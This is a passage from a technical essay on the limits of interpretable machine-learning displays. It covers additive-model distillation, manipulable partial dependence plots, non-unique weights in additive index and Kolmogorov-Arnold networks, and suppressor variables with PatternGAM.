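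Adding the interaction terms back removes the scatter but can add many terms. For a classifier with ten features, the dots are certain to form a single curve only when every group of features has its own term, and that curve is then one of 1,023 terms. Terms for larger groups are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a function made of a single seven-feature interaction and could reliably detect the interaction, but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. Using too few samples also produced false effects for smaller groups.

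### Additive models that imitate other models

One can also train an additive model to copy an opaque one. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) call the opaque model, a neural network, the teacher and the additive copy the student. The student learns from the same features, but its target is the network's score for each case instead of the real outcome. The student's curves are then an additive summary of the network.

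Fidelity measures how closely the student's scores match the teacher's on test data, and accuracy measures how well the student predicts the real outcomes. On loan risk scores, two students matched the network with errors of about 1.7, compared with 3.9 for summed partial dependence curves and 4.8 for summed curves made from Shapley values. On another credit dataset, every method had an error between 0.14 and 0.16. The comparison favors the students because they are trained to minimize the error that fidelity measures.

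On the pneumonia data, the student built from trees matched the network better than the Shapley curves did, with an error of 0.35 against 0.46, but both predicted deaths about equally well, with AUCs of 0.822 and 0.823. High accuracy in predicting outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the curves describe the network.

High fidelity has limits too. Tan and colleagues explain that if the teacher contains interactions, the student's curves absorb the part that an additive model can approximate, and the rest is left over as error. How much they absorb depends on the data. Apley compares partial dependence and ALE on the model x1·x2, where both features are standard normal, and the comparison can be extended to the other methods. With a correlation of 0.9, the centred curves for x1 are:

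| Method | Curve for x1 |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 |
| Average over real cases with similar x1 | 0.90·(x1² − 1) |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.45·(x1² − 1) |
| Average height of the Shapley dots | 0.45·(x1² − 1) |
| Best additive imitation | 0.50·(x1² − 1) |

(Apley's paper gives the ALE curve at twice this height, but Grömping's general formula, like a direct calculation, includes a factor of one half.)

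All five curves are correct results of their own calculations, but none of them is the effect of x1 in the model. That effect is a straight line with slope x2. No single additive account of the model is the right one, because the model is not a sum of one-feature functions and each method handles the non-additive part differently.

The additive imitation nevertheless has excellent fidelity, accounting for about 99% of the variance in the model's predictions, because x1 and x2 nearly always have the same sign and similar size, which makes their product close to the average of their squares. For an unusual case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the imitation predicts 0.9 and the model predicts −1. At a correlation of 0.5 the best imitation accounts for 64% of the variance, and at a correlation of zero it accounts for none, though the model is unchanged. A fidelity score therefore applies only to populations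 like the one in the test data, and it can't show that the imitation would respond to a change in one feature as the model does.

### Plots that can be made to look harmless

A partial dependence plot is computed partly from predictions for inputs that no real person resembles. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, show that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They altered models of car-insurance claims and of reoffending so that the plots for features such as age and race looked neutral, while nearly all the predictions for real people stayed the same. In a simulation, many weak correlations between features were enough for this to work. The scenario assumes that the auditor can examine the plots and the data but not the code.

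The risk matters in practice because American insurance regulators, in their guidance, expect insurers that use tree-based models to submit plots of how each feature relates to the outcome. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to certify that a model doesn't discriminate. They recommend checking how the features depend on one another before interpreting such plots, and drawing all the ICE curves. In the reoffending data, drawing all the curves exposed the manipulation, but drawing only those for the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less. Xin and colleagues warn that a more careful manipulation might be harder to see. They also suggest fitting an additive model to the suspect model and checking where its curves differ from the partial dependence plots.

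In a later article for business readers, Huang and Hooker recommend comparing a model's actual outputs across groups of real customers. This avoids the artificial inputs that the manipulation relies on. But such a comparison mixes the effects of correlated features. It can show that older drivers get higher quotes without showing whether the model uses age or a feature correlated with it.

The same trick would fail on a purely additive model, because the plotted age curve contributes to every real prediction. But a developer could flatten that curve by moving the effect of age into the curves of correlated features, and older drivers would still pay more.

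## Projection coefficients and the curves they feed

In an additive index model, a feature has no curve of its own. It affects the prediction through its weight in every row of the display, and each row has a different curve. To find the effect of a small change in feature j on one case's prediction, one multiplies each of its weights by the slope of the curve that the weight feeds, and adds up the products:

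effect of xj = b1j·g1′(b1·x) + b2j·g2′(b2·x) + ... + bKj·gK′(bK·x)

Here bkj is the weight of feature j in row k, and gk′(bk·x) is the slope of that row's curve at the case's weighted sum. The bar chart shows the weights but not the slopes, so the bars alone don't show a feature's effect.

### What a bar leaves out

If a row has weights of 0.6 for x1 and 0.8 for x2, and its curve is z², where z is the weighted sum, the bar for x1 is 0.6 in every case, but the effect of changing x1 varies. When both features are 1, z is 1.4 and the slope of the curve is 2.8, so the prediction rises with x1 at a rate of 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68. When both are −1, the prediction falls with x1 at the same rate. When both are 0, a small change in x1 has practically no effect.

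Bar lengths also depend on units. Recording income in euros instead of thousands of euros divides its weight by 1,000 and changes no prediction. The scale of a whole row is arbitrary too. *A Consistent and Scalable Algorithm for Best Subset Selection in Single Index* (2023) notes that, in models with a single row, the curve can absorb any rescaling of the weights. Doubling every weight and stretching the curve to twice its width gives the same model, as does reversing the weights' signs and flipping the curve left to right.

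A common convention scales each row's weights so that their squares add up to one, and fixes the sign of one weight. The bars within a row are then comparable if the features share a scale. A long bar in one row may still matter less than a short bar in another row with a steeper curve. Chen and Samworth (2014) also point out in *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints* that the order of the rows carries no information.

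In the extreme case, the curve is flat and the weights have no effect. In one of Vaughan and colleagues' networks, a row had a small non-zero weight for a pure noise feature, but the row's curve was constant at zero. *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (Chen, Vaughan and colleagues, 2020) reports rows that combined three features but contributed almost nothing to the prediction. Someone looking for interactions in the bar charts would have counted these rows as interactions.

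The opposite mistake is to ignore a tiny weight that feeds a steep curve. Chen and Samworth study models in which the analyst restricts the shape of each curve beforehand, for example by allowing it only to rise. In one of their examples, there are four cases and two features, each 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 only when both features are 1. If each row uses one feature, the best rising curves predict −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Changing the weights very slightly allows a perfect fit. The table shows one way to do this with the same rising curve g in both rows.

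| Case | 0.99·x1 − 0.01·x2 | Height of g | 0.99·x2 − 0.01·x1 | Height of g | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only x2 | −0.01 | −0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 |

Rounding the weights of −0.01 to zero changes the prediction for a case with only one of the features from 0 to 0.5. Yet these weights would be invisible on a printed bar chart, and the model would look like two separate effects.

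### An additive index model as a neural network

The explainable neural network of Vaughan and colleagues has three parts. A projection layer computes K weighted sums of the features. Each sum goes into its own subnetwork, a small neural network with one input and one output and no connection to the others, which learns a ridge function. A combination layer multiplies the output of each subnetwork by one more weight and adds up the results:

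f(x) = μ + γ1·h1(β1·x) + γ2·h2(β2·x) + ... + γK·hK(βK·x)

Friedman and Stuetzle's procedure searched for one direction at a time. Here, gradient training fits all the weights and curves together, which makes large data sets manageable. Vaughan and colleagues found that subnetwork size mattered little and that two hidden layers of 12 and 6 units were enough.

To keep the model readable, training adds two L1 penalties, each proportional to a sum of absolute values. The penalty on the projection coefficients β leaves few features in each row, and the penalty on the γs switches off unneeded rows. But Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019) point out in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* that the split between γ and h is not unique unless something fixes the size of each h. Training can halve γ and double h, which lowers the penalty and leaves the predictions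 unchanged.

In a warm-up example, the outcome was the sum of a linear term in x1, a quadratic in x2 and a cubic in x3. Two other features were noise. A network with five subnetworks used three, each with a non-zero weight for just one feature. The result is an additive model whose rows can be read as shape plots.

Vaughan and colleagues draw a second display with one curve per feature. Each curve shows how the prediction changes with that feature when all the others are zero, which is their average if the data are standardized. They call these curves conditional effects.

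The first of their two main simulations used

y = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2² + 0.5·x3·x4 + 0.3·x5² + noise

with six independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sixth of which had no effect. The network started with 20 subnetworks and reached a mean squared error of 0.0028 on held-out data. The noise alone accounts for 0.0025. Five ridge functions were still active after training. One was a straight line, mainly in x1, and two were quadratics for x2 and x5. The last two were quadratics that both used x3 and x4, with equal weights in one row and opposite signs in the other. Together they represent the product, by the same difference of squares that Friedman and Stuetzle's algorithm found.

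The conditional effects of x3 and x4 were both flat. When x4 is 0, the two squares cancel whatever x3 is, so the flat line for x3 is correct there. But raising x3 from −1 to 1 raises the outcome by 1 when x4 is 1 and lowers it by 1 when x4 is −1. The product of x3 and x4 accounts for about a fifth of the outcome's variance, yet a reader who checked only the one-feature plots would discard both features.

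In the second simulation, the outcome was exp(x1)·sin(x2) plus noise, with two irrelevant features. No finite sum of ridge functions equals this product exactly, but the network came close with two:

f2(−0.43·x1 + 0.33·x2) + f5(0.46·x1 + 0.34·x2)

The model's error was 0.0122 with a noise floor of 0.01, so it explained more than 99% of the variance of the noise-free outcome. In the formula that generated the data, x2 matters more than x1. Replacing exp(x1) with its average leaves a function of x2 alone that still accounts for 76% of the variance. The feature x1 only changes the size of x2's effect, and it has no effect when x2 is zero. Yet the bar for x1 is longer than the bar for x2 in both rows. The features have the same range, so units don't explain the difference, and a reader would probably rank x1 first.

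Vaughan and colleagues call this network explainable but low in recoverability, because its display shows how it computes its predictions but not how the data were generated. In their view, the first simulation achieves both explainability and recoverability. They add that recovery may not be desirable when the true process is very complicated, since an additive approximation can be easier to understand. That is a fair defence of approximation, but a reader still cannot assume that the display describes the true process. The second network predicts from two weighted sums of x1 and x2, although the data were generated without any such sums.

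### Different weights for the same product

The first simulation is less clear-cut than it looks. Expanding the squares shows that (a·x1 + b·x2)² − (a·x1 − b·x2)² = 4ab·x1·x2, so for any non-zero a and b,

x1·x2 = c(a·x1 + b·x2)² − c(a·x1 − b·x2)², with c = 1/(4ab)

Vaughan and colleagues give this identity, with a² + b² = 1, to show that their network can represent a product. It also shows that the weights are not unique. One model could use a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, and another a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, with c about 0.52 in both. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the weighted sums are 1.0 and 0.2 in the first model and 1.1 and 0.5 in the second. The difference of their squares is 0.96 in both models, and multiplying it by c gives the correct product, 0.5.

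The two models have identical curves and make identical predictions for every possible input, but the bars for x2 are longer in one and the bars for x1 are longer in the other. This happens because the same function can be displayed correctly in several ways, as with the unpurified heat maps described earlier. Correlation does not cause the difference, and more data would not remove it.

The L1 penalty does not reliably break the tie between equal and unequal weights. When the squares of a row's weights add up to one, the absolute weights add up to 1.41 if a and b are equal and to 1.40 if they are 0.6 and 0.8, so a penalty on the weights slightly favours the unequal pair. The multiplier c is 0.50 for the equal pair and 0.52 for the unequal pair, so a penalty on the size of the curves favours the equal pair. The outcome depends on how strong each penalty is.

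All these versions have the same sum, so a reader who adds the two rows together and draws the result as a heat map of x1 and x2 gets the same picture from each. Chen and colleagues do something similar. Their method first fits an additive model, then fits explainable networks to what is left over. It repeats each stage several times, so there can be dozens of rows. It counts a feature as active in a row if the absolute value of its weight exceeds a threshold, and adds up all rows that have the same active features. For example, rows with weights (0.9, 0.9, 0.01) and (0.9, −0.9, 0.05) both count as interactions of the first two features, and the method reports their sum as a single term.

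The grouping depends on the threshold, which Chen and colleagues recommend setting between 0.15 and 0.3. They found the results generally stable within a certain range, partly because analysts usually rescale the inputs before training. In one test, the data contained an interaction of x4, x5 and x6 and another of x5, x6 and x7. The method reported a single interaction of all four features; with a higher threshold, it would have reported x4, x5 and x6 instead. In another test, it found the two strongest interactions but missed two weak ones.

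The product shows that a threshold can hide an interaction even when the function contains nothing else. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.995, the identity still holds exactly, with c at about 2.5. Under any threshold in the recommended range, the weight of 0.1 would count as inactive and both rows would count as effects of x2 alone, so the report would contain no interaction.

### Conditions for unique weights

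Products are a special case, and other functions do determine their weights. Earlier writers had called it an open question whether any useful restrictions make additive index models identifiable. In *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, Yuan (2011) proved that the weights and curves are unique if the lists of weights are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a combination of the others, and at most one ridge function is quadratic. When several are quadratic, the remaining curves and their weights are still unique, but the quadratic ones are not.

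The version that Yang and colleagues quote also requires that at most one ridge function be linear, and that its weights be perpendicular to those of every other row. (Two lists of weights are perpendicular, or orthogonal, if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero.) Without the second requirement, the linear row's weights would not be unique. Suppose one row is the straight line w·x and another has the curve g(v·x). Adding 5·(v·x) to the curved row and subtracting it from the straight one leaves their sum unchanged. The straight row is still straight, but its weights are now w − 5v, and the 5 could be any number. Requiring the straight row's weights to be perpendicular to v leaves only one choice.

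These conditions assume agreed conventions for shifting, scaling and mirroring. *Projection-pursuit Bayesian regression for symmetric matrix predictors* (2024) drops the limit on quadratics for a related model whose features form a symmetric matrix, but still allows only one linear ridge function.

Linear independence also limits the number of rows, because six features allow at most six independent lists of weights. Vaughan and colleagues' first network began with 20 rows for six features, and only the penalties reduced that to five. *Dimension reduction and parameter estimation for additive index models* (Ruan and Yuan, 2010) also uses a penalty to select the model while fitting it.

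By Yuan's result, that first simulation has only one row that the function determines, the straight line in x1. The other four are quadratic, and even the two that belong to single features could look different. For any u and v,

u² + v² = ½(u + v)² + ½(u − v)²

If u² is the term 0.5·x2² and v² is 0.3·x5², the right-hand side has two rows that each mix x2 with x5. A reader who saw those rows would suspect an interaction between x2 and x5, though the function has none. The L1 penalty probably explains why the network found the simpler version. Vaughan and colleagues therefore recovered the generating function, but the penalty had helped determine how it was displayed.

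Yuan's conditions apply to exact formulas, but a fitted model is estimated from a finite sample. Over a narrow range, almost any smooth curve is close to a quadratic, so the conditions can hold while the data leave the weights nearly as undetermined as they are for the product. Even a unique weight may not be informative about its own feature, because that feature may be a suppressor variable.

### Perpendicular weights

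Yang and colleagues remove much of the freedom by requiring the rows of weights to be perpendicular to one another. Their network also penalizes wiggly curves, and it rescales every ridge function to have mean zero and variance one, which fixes the problem with γ and h. They prove that with perpendicular weights the model is identifiable if at most one ridge function is linear and the quadratic ones, however many there are, all have different coefficients.

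The proof collects all the quadratic rows into one symmetric matrix of coefficients, with an entry for each pair of features. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, they are the eigenvectors of this matrix and the coefficients of the curves are its eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix has only one set of eigenvectors, apart from their signs, when its non-zero eigenvalues are all different.

For the product, the weights (a, b) and (a, −b) are perpendicular only if a² − b² = 0, so a and b must be equal if both are positive. That rules out 0.6 with 0.8, in either order. The first simulation of Vaughan and colleagues also becomes unique under this rule, because its quadratic coefficients are 0.5, 0.3, 0.25 and −0.25.

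Yang and colleagues show with counterexamples that the remaining conditions are necessary. The function x1 by itself is the sum of two straight rows with perpendicular weights:

x1 = ½(x1 + x2) + ½(x1 − x2)

The bars for x2 are as long as those for x1, although x2 has no effect. Similarly, x1² + x2² has equal coefficients, so rotating its two rows by any angle leaves the function unchanged. Nearly equal coefficients cause almost as much trouble in practice. If the coefficients are 0.50 and 0.48 and the features are independent and standard normal, a display rotated by 45 degrees, with 0.49 in both rows, changes the predictions by a root mean square of only 0.02. One could not tell the two displays apart with a small or noisy sample.

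The reason for requiring perpendicular weights is less clear. Yang and colleagues argue that without this constraint the rows are often correlated or even identical, and that perpendicular weights give a rotation of the data, as in principal component analysis. These arguments support the constraint as a way to get a tidy display, but they are no reason to expect the process behind the data to have perpendicular weights.

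The rule also depends on the units. Suppose x1 is recorded in a unit half as large, so that all its values double. The rule then requires equal weights on the new x1 and x2. In the old units, the weighted sum is 2·x1 + x2, and the weights are 0.89 and 0.45. Equal bars in the product therefore mean only that the analyst chose a particular scale for each feature. If the analyst standardizes the features, the scale comes from the training population.

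Where Yuan's conditions hold, the projection coefficients are unique, so the rule isn't needed to choose them and may exclude the correct ones. Suppose risk depends on a cubic curve of age and a wave-shaped curve of age plus weight. The coefficient lists, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), are independent but far from perpendicular, so a model constrained to perpendicular rows cannot represent them exactly with two rows. Where Yuan's conditions fail, the rule selects one of many equally correct displays. This can still be useful because two analysts who follow the same convention will get the same bars.

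The experiments of Yang and colleagues illustrate a further benefit when data are limited. They generated ten features, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and compared their constrained network with the original version. In the scenario whose true weights were perpendicular, the original network spread one sine curve over two similar rows, while the constrained network recovered all four true rows. With 10,000 cases, the test errors were 1.005 and 1.004, of which noise accounts for 1, so accuracy did not show which display was right. The scenario suits the constraint, and the published plots come from one of ten repetitions.

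When the true weights were slightly off perpendicular, the constrained network still gave a good approximation, while the original network mixed a linear term into other rows. In a scenario with a sine wave multiplied by an exponential, the constraint raised the error from 1.003 to 1.027. Yang and colleagues concede that requiring perpendicular weights may be too strict for high accuracy, and suggest allowing nearly perpendicular ones.

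Some minimum angle between rows does seem necessary. Chen and Samworth show that two rows with almost the same weights can fit any outcomes, even if one curve can only rise and the other can only fall. With weights of (1, 0) and (1 − ε, ε), and a small enough ε, both rows put the cases in the same order, by x1. The rising curve can then account for every increase in the outcome from one case to the next, and the falling curve for every decrease, so the model reproduces the data perfectly, including the noise. The display would show two nearly identical bar charts beside two steep, opposite curves, which is a good reason to suspect the fit. Chen and Samworth exclude such fits by requiring a minimum separation between the rows, which is a much weaker requirement than a right angle.

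Weighted sums can be correlated even when their weights are perpendicular. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, for example, but their weighted sums are the original features, which may be correlated. Mixing features can increase the correlation. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, as in the tests just described, x1 + x2 and x3 + x4 have perpendicular weights and a correlation of 0.67. The earlier points about moving a shape from one curve to another apply to these sums too, so the data may still not determine which row a shape should be attributed to.

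Yang and colleagues fitted their network to about seven million accepted and declined applications to the lending platform LendingClub. The fitted network had roughly one row per feature, so it was in effect an additive model. The applicant's risk score accounted for 45% of the total importance and length of employment for 22%. The perpendicularity rule did not help separate these features, because rows that use different single features always satisfy it. If the risk score partly reflects a steady job, the split of importance between the two is as uncertain as in any other additive model.

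Requiring the sums to be uncorrelated instead would make the weights change with the population. Curves with zero correlation can also still be far from unique, as the example of two identical features showed.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network goes one step further and replaces each weight with a curve. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, analyse a version with two layers:

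f(x) = g1(ψ11(x1) + ... + ψ1d(xd)) + ... + gQ(ψQ1(x1) + ... + ψQd(xd))

Each of the Q units adds up inner curves ψ, one per feature, and passes the sum through an outer curve g. If all the inner curves are straight lines through zero, their slopes are projection coefficients and the model is an additive index model. In deeper networks, the output of one layer of curves is the input to the next. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a 1950s theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and one-variable functions.

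Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced these networks in 2024 and presented them as more interpretable than ordinary neural networks. Every learned part is a curve, so a person can draw it, recognise it as a sine or a logarithm, and write the whole network as a formula. For positive features, one unit can represent a product as exp(log x1 + log x2), and a reader who recognised the two logarithms and the exponential would have found a correct formula. But a network with two units and straight lines for its inner curves could represent the same product as a difference of squares, and its curves would suggest quite different steps.

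Wei Liu and colleagues prove that centring, which settles the constants in an additive model, does not make the curves unique here, even with a fixed number of units. If all the inner curves of a unit are multiplied by a non-zero number a, and the outer curve g(u) is replaced by g(u/a), the division undoes the multiplication and the unit's output is the same for every input. Inner curves that averaged zero still do, and the outer curve's average over the data is unchanged because its height for each case is the same as before. All the constraints therefore hold for any non-zero a.

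In the product example, a = 2 gives the inner curves 2·log x1 and 2·log x2 and the outer curve exp(u/2). So the steepness of an inner curve has no meaning by itself, and neither does the length of a bar. With a = −1, every inner curve turns upside down, so a rising curve doesn't show that the prediction rises with the feature.

Scale is easy to fix by convention. For a single unit with at least two features that matter and an outer curve that always rises or always falls, Liu and colleagues prove that centring the inner curves and fixing their total size makes everything unique except for one overall sign. The problem is more serious with several units, because if two outer curves are straight lines, one can split each feature's effect between those two units in any way, and no rule about scale prevents it. Liu and colleagues leave open which conditions would make networks with several units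 unique.

A good fit is no evidence that the curves have converged. In one of their simulations, the prediction error fell 38-fold as the sample grew from 400 to 25,600 cases. They point out that the signs of the inner curves could keep flipping across a sequence of such fits, so that the curves never converge even though the predictions steadily improve.

Another weakness of the outer curves is that some stretches may have little or no data behind them. Liu and colleagues bounded the outer curves' coefficients for this reason, and the bound took effect in 676 of 1,120 fits. Without it, some coefficients would have reached several thousand instead of staying below ten. Where data are sparse or absent, the height of the curve reflects the bound more than the data. A reader of an age curve already knows that patients over 100 are rare. But the horizontal axis of an outer curve is a sum of other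 learned curves and has no natural unit, so a reader can find the empty stretches only if the plot also shows where the training cases lie.

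## Features the model uses that do not predict or cause the outcome

A weight or a curve can mislead even when the data determine it exactly. Suppose an outcome y and a disturbance d are independent of each other, and the two features are

x1 = y + d

x2 = d

The model x1 − x2 predicts y perfectly, because the disturbance cancels. Yet x2 has no relation to y, so someone who knew only x2 could do no better than guess the average. The model gives x2 a weight of −1 because subtracting x2 removes the disturbance from x1, which makes x2 a suppressor variable. The model's shape plots are a rising line for x1 and an equally steep falling line for x2. A reader who takes the plots as findings about the data would wrongly report that y falls as x2 rises. More data would not correct this error, because the best model includes the falling line.

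Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their simulation,

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrate + 40·diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for 15% of patients and 0 for the rest, regardless of what they ate. The carbohydrate in the breakfast has a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The best possible model is additive on the log-odds scale, with a slope of 0.4 for glucose and −0.16 for carbohydrate. If two patients have the same glucose reading and one ate 25 units more carbohydrate, that patient's log-odds of diabetes are lower by 4, which divides the odds by about 55. This is because a large breakfast explains part of a high reading and leaves less for diabetes to explain, not because it protects against diabetes.

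Suppressors can also occur in realistic settings. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may have to compare each reading with the norm for the patient's age. If normal pressure rises with age, the model's age curve will fall, and a reader could wrongly conclude that older people are at lower risk.

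A suppressor can even look like the most important feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. With only two features, this depends on the units, since recording d at half its size doubles its weight. A suppressor can look most important whatever the units when there are more features. Suppose five features each equal y + d plus their own noise, a sixth feature is d, and y, d and the noises each have a variance of 1. The best linear model gives each of the five features a weight of 1/6 and d a weight of −5/6. The contributions of d then have a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 0.29 for each informative feature.

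### Activation patterns

Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014, in work on brain imaging, and proposed a different quantity to read. The weights describe how to extract the output from the features. The activation pattern describes how each feature varies with the output:

aj = Cov(xj, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

This is the slope one gets by regressing feature j on the model's output. In the example the output is x1 − x2 = y, so

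a1 = Cov(y + d, y) / Var(y) = Var(y) / Var(y) = 1

a2 = Cov(d, y) / Var(y) = 0

Both results follow from y and d being independent, which makes their covariance zero. The weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). When the output is higher by 1, on average x1 is higher by 1 and x2 is the same.

Although the formula contains the model's output, the pattern provides very little information about the model. If a linear model is fitted by least squares, its errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so Cov(xj, f(x)) equals Cov(xj, y). Apart from the divisor, which is the same for all features, one could compute the pattern from the data without fitting a model.

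### PatternGAM

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend activation patterns to shape functions and call the method PatternGAM. The height of a feature's curve takes the place of the feature, and the prediction on the link scale, g(ŷ), takes the place of the output:

ai = Cov(fi(xi), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

For the breakfast model, this gives 1 for glucose and 0 for carbohydrate. In any purely additive model, the curves add up to g(ŷ), so the values add up to 1 and each is a share of the variance in the predictions. A share can be negative if its curve mostly offsets the others.

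Clark and colleagues find these values hard to interpret because the original curves can have any scale. They therefore add a refit with one feature at a time. A logistic regression predicts the outcome from the height of a single curve, and the result is a new curve,

new fi(xi) = bi·fi(xi) + ci

where bi and ci are the fitted slope and intercept. The refit keeps the curve's shape but can shrink it, stretch it or turn it upside down. For carbohydrate, b is zero and the new curve is flat.

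The refit reverses the slope of a curve when a feature carries a little information about the outcome but the model mainly uses it to remove noise. If x2 is d + 0.2·y instead of d, the perfect model is 1.25·x1 − 1.25·x2. Its line for x2 still falls, although x2 tends to rise with y. If y and d each have a variance of 1, and ordinary regression replaces logistic regression because y is a number, the refit changes the slope from −1.25 to +0.19.

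The method is based on what Clark and colleagues call the statistical association property, which is that a method should credit a feature with importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. The refit has this property because a feature independent of the outcome gives a curve whose heights are also independent of the outcome, so b is zero apart from sampling error. The original curves don't have this property, and neither do importance scores based on their spread.

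The property rules out false credit, but a method that has it can still miss an association. Suppose d has a standard normal distribution and y is d² plus independent noise with a variance of 1, while x1 and x2 are y + d and d as before. The model x1 − x2 still predicts y perfectly, and the curve for x2 is still a falling line. But y is now high at both ends of x2's range, and rescaling a straight line cannot reproduce that shape, so b is zero. The refitted plot is flat even though x2 alone accounts for two-thirds of the variance in y. Fitting a new curve to x2 alone would show the U-shape.

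PatternGAM's refitted curves also lose the exactness that made shape plots attractive, because they no longer add up to the prediction. In the original example, with variances of 1, the refit gives x1 a slope of 0.5 and x2 a slope of 0. For a case with y = 1 and d = 2, the model correctly computes 3 − 2 = 1, but the refitted curves add up to 1.5.

Clark and colleagues tested the method on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which the right answer is known. *EXACT* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the model has to distinguish images with a T-shaped pattern near the top left corner from images with an L-shaped pattern near the bottom right. In some versions the background noise is smoothed, so neighbouring pixels have similar noise. A pixel just outside the T contains no information about which pattern is present, but it shares noise with pixels inside the T, so it is a suppressor.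 A good explanation should highlight only the pattern.

Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM improves significantly on popular attribution methods and on the usual reading of additive models. Their score is a form of the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the highlighted importance would have to move to match the true pattern. They adapted it to leave out false negatives, so a method isn't penalized for missing part of the pattern. The result is evidence that PatternGAM avoids crediting the wrong pixels, but not that it finds all the right ones. The benchmark also assumes that crediting suppressor pixels is wrong, so its results can't be used to test that assumption.

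Clark and colleagues also applied PatternGAM to COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, and to MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records. In a model of hospital deaths, they identify one feature that the model uses although it is uninformative about mortality, and another that is somewhat informative but that the model uses in the opposite direction. A third feature predicts death by itself, but the joint model does not use it. They label it an indirect cause, but the plots cannot establish this, because a near-duplicate of another feature would look the same. Since the true role of these features is unknown, the case studies show how one might use PatternGAM but do not test whether it is right.

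### Should a suppressor count as important?

Whatever the data say about x2, the model uses it. Raising x2 by 1 lowers the prediction by 1. In the original example, with variances of 1, the mean squared error depends heavily on what happens to x2:

| What happens to x2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The model gets the true value | 0 |
| An analyst drops x2 and refits the model | 0.5 |
| The sensor sticks at the average of x2 | 1 |
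| Someone shuffles the values of x2 between cases | 2 |

Predicting the average of y for everyone, without any features, has an error of 1. A stuck sensor makes the model no better than this baseline, and shuffling x2 makes it worse than the baseline. So x2 is important to the engineer who maintains the sensor.

Most explanation methods support the engineer's view. Wilming and colleagues derived the results of a range of methods for a slightly more general version of the example. Partial dependence plots, permutation importance, LIME and the usual forms of Shapley values all credit the suppressor when the noise in the two features is correlated. Activation patterns do not, and neither does the average prediction over real cases with similar values of x2. Wilming and colleagues count crediting the suppressor as a failure, under a definition of importance they call tentative. They also cite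 2020 work by Dominik Janzing and colleagues that favours interventional Shapley values over observational ones. In an additive model, the interventional values credit a suppressor with its whole curve.

The argument for the association rule is based on how people use explanations. Wilming and colleagues argue that people told a feature is important will assume it is related to the outcome. Clark and colleagues list the possible consequences: a reviewer may reject a sound model because it relies on an apparently irrelevant feature, a researcher may waste time on a hypothesis about a suppressor, or someone may try to improve an outcome by manipulating a suppressor.

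These risks are real, but the rule doesn't remove all of them. For example, a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 has a score of 1. The smallest change that brings the score to zero lowers x1 by 0.5 and raises x2 by 0.5. Changing x2 would not affect y, as Clark and colleagues warn. But if x1 is only a measurement of y, changing x1 would not affect y either, even though x1 passes the association test. Justifying an intervention requires evidence that the feature causes y, which association cannot provide.

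A reviewer may also need the information that the correction removes. Suppose two patients aged 40 and 80 both have a blood pressure of 140, and the model gives the older one a lower risk because 140 is closer to normal at that age. The difference is due entirely to age, so a flat age plot would mislead a patient who asks about the difference and an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age. The model may also fail when the suppressor changes. If a new instrument records x2 as 2d, the prediction becomes y − d and the error rises from 0 to 1. A reviewer who saw only the pattern (1, 0) would have no reason to check that instrument.

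The original curve is therefore the right one for explaining or contesting a prediction, auditing the model, editing it or maintaining its inputs. The refitted curve is better for describing which measurements go with a disease, or for choosing a measurement that a clinic could use alone. The best way to decide whether x2 is worth collecting is to compare the errors of models trained with and without it, which are 0 and 0.5 here. Showing the two curves side by side takes little effort, and a difference between them may mean that the model is using a feature to correct others.

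Interactions are a harder problem for the rule. Martin and Haufe argue that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, even though Haufe helped develop the rule. Their example is an outcome equal to the product of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. They state that neither feature is informative alone, but this is a slip, because the outcome averages 0.5 when the first feature is 1 and 0.25 overall. The claim holds for the earlier product of features that are −1 or 1, where a one-feature refit would reject both.

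*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example that combines an interaction with a suppressor. The outcome is the sign of the product of two independent signals, s1 and s2. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. The best classifier uses the sign of (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), so x3 only removes the noise d. None of the three features is associated with the outcome by itself, so a one-feature test cannot distinguish the suppressor from the features that carry the signals. The paper's method, PatternLocal, applies the correction to a local approximation around each case and gives x3 zero importance in this example.

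### When a curve is the effect of changing a feature

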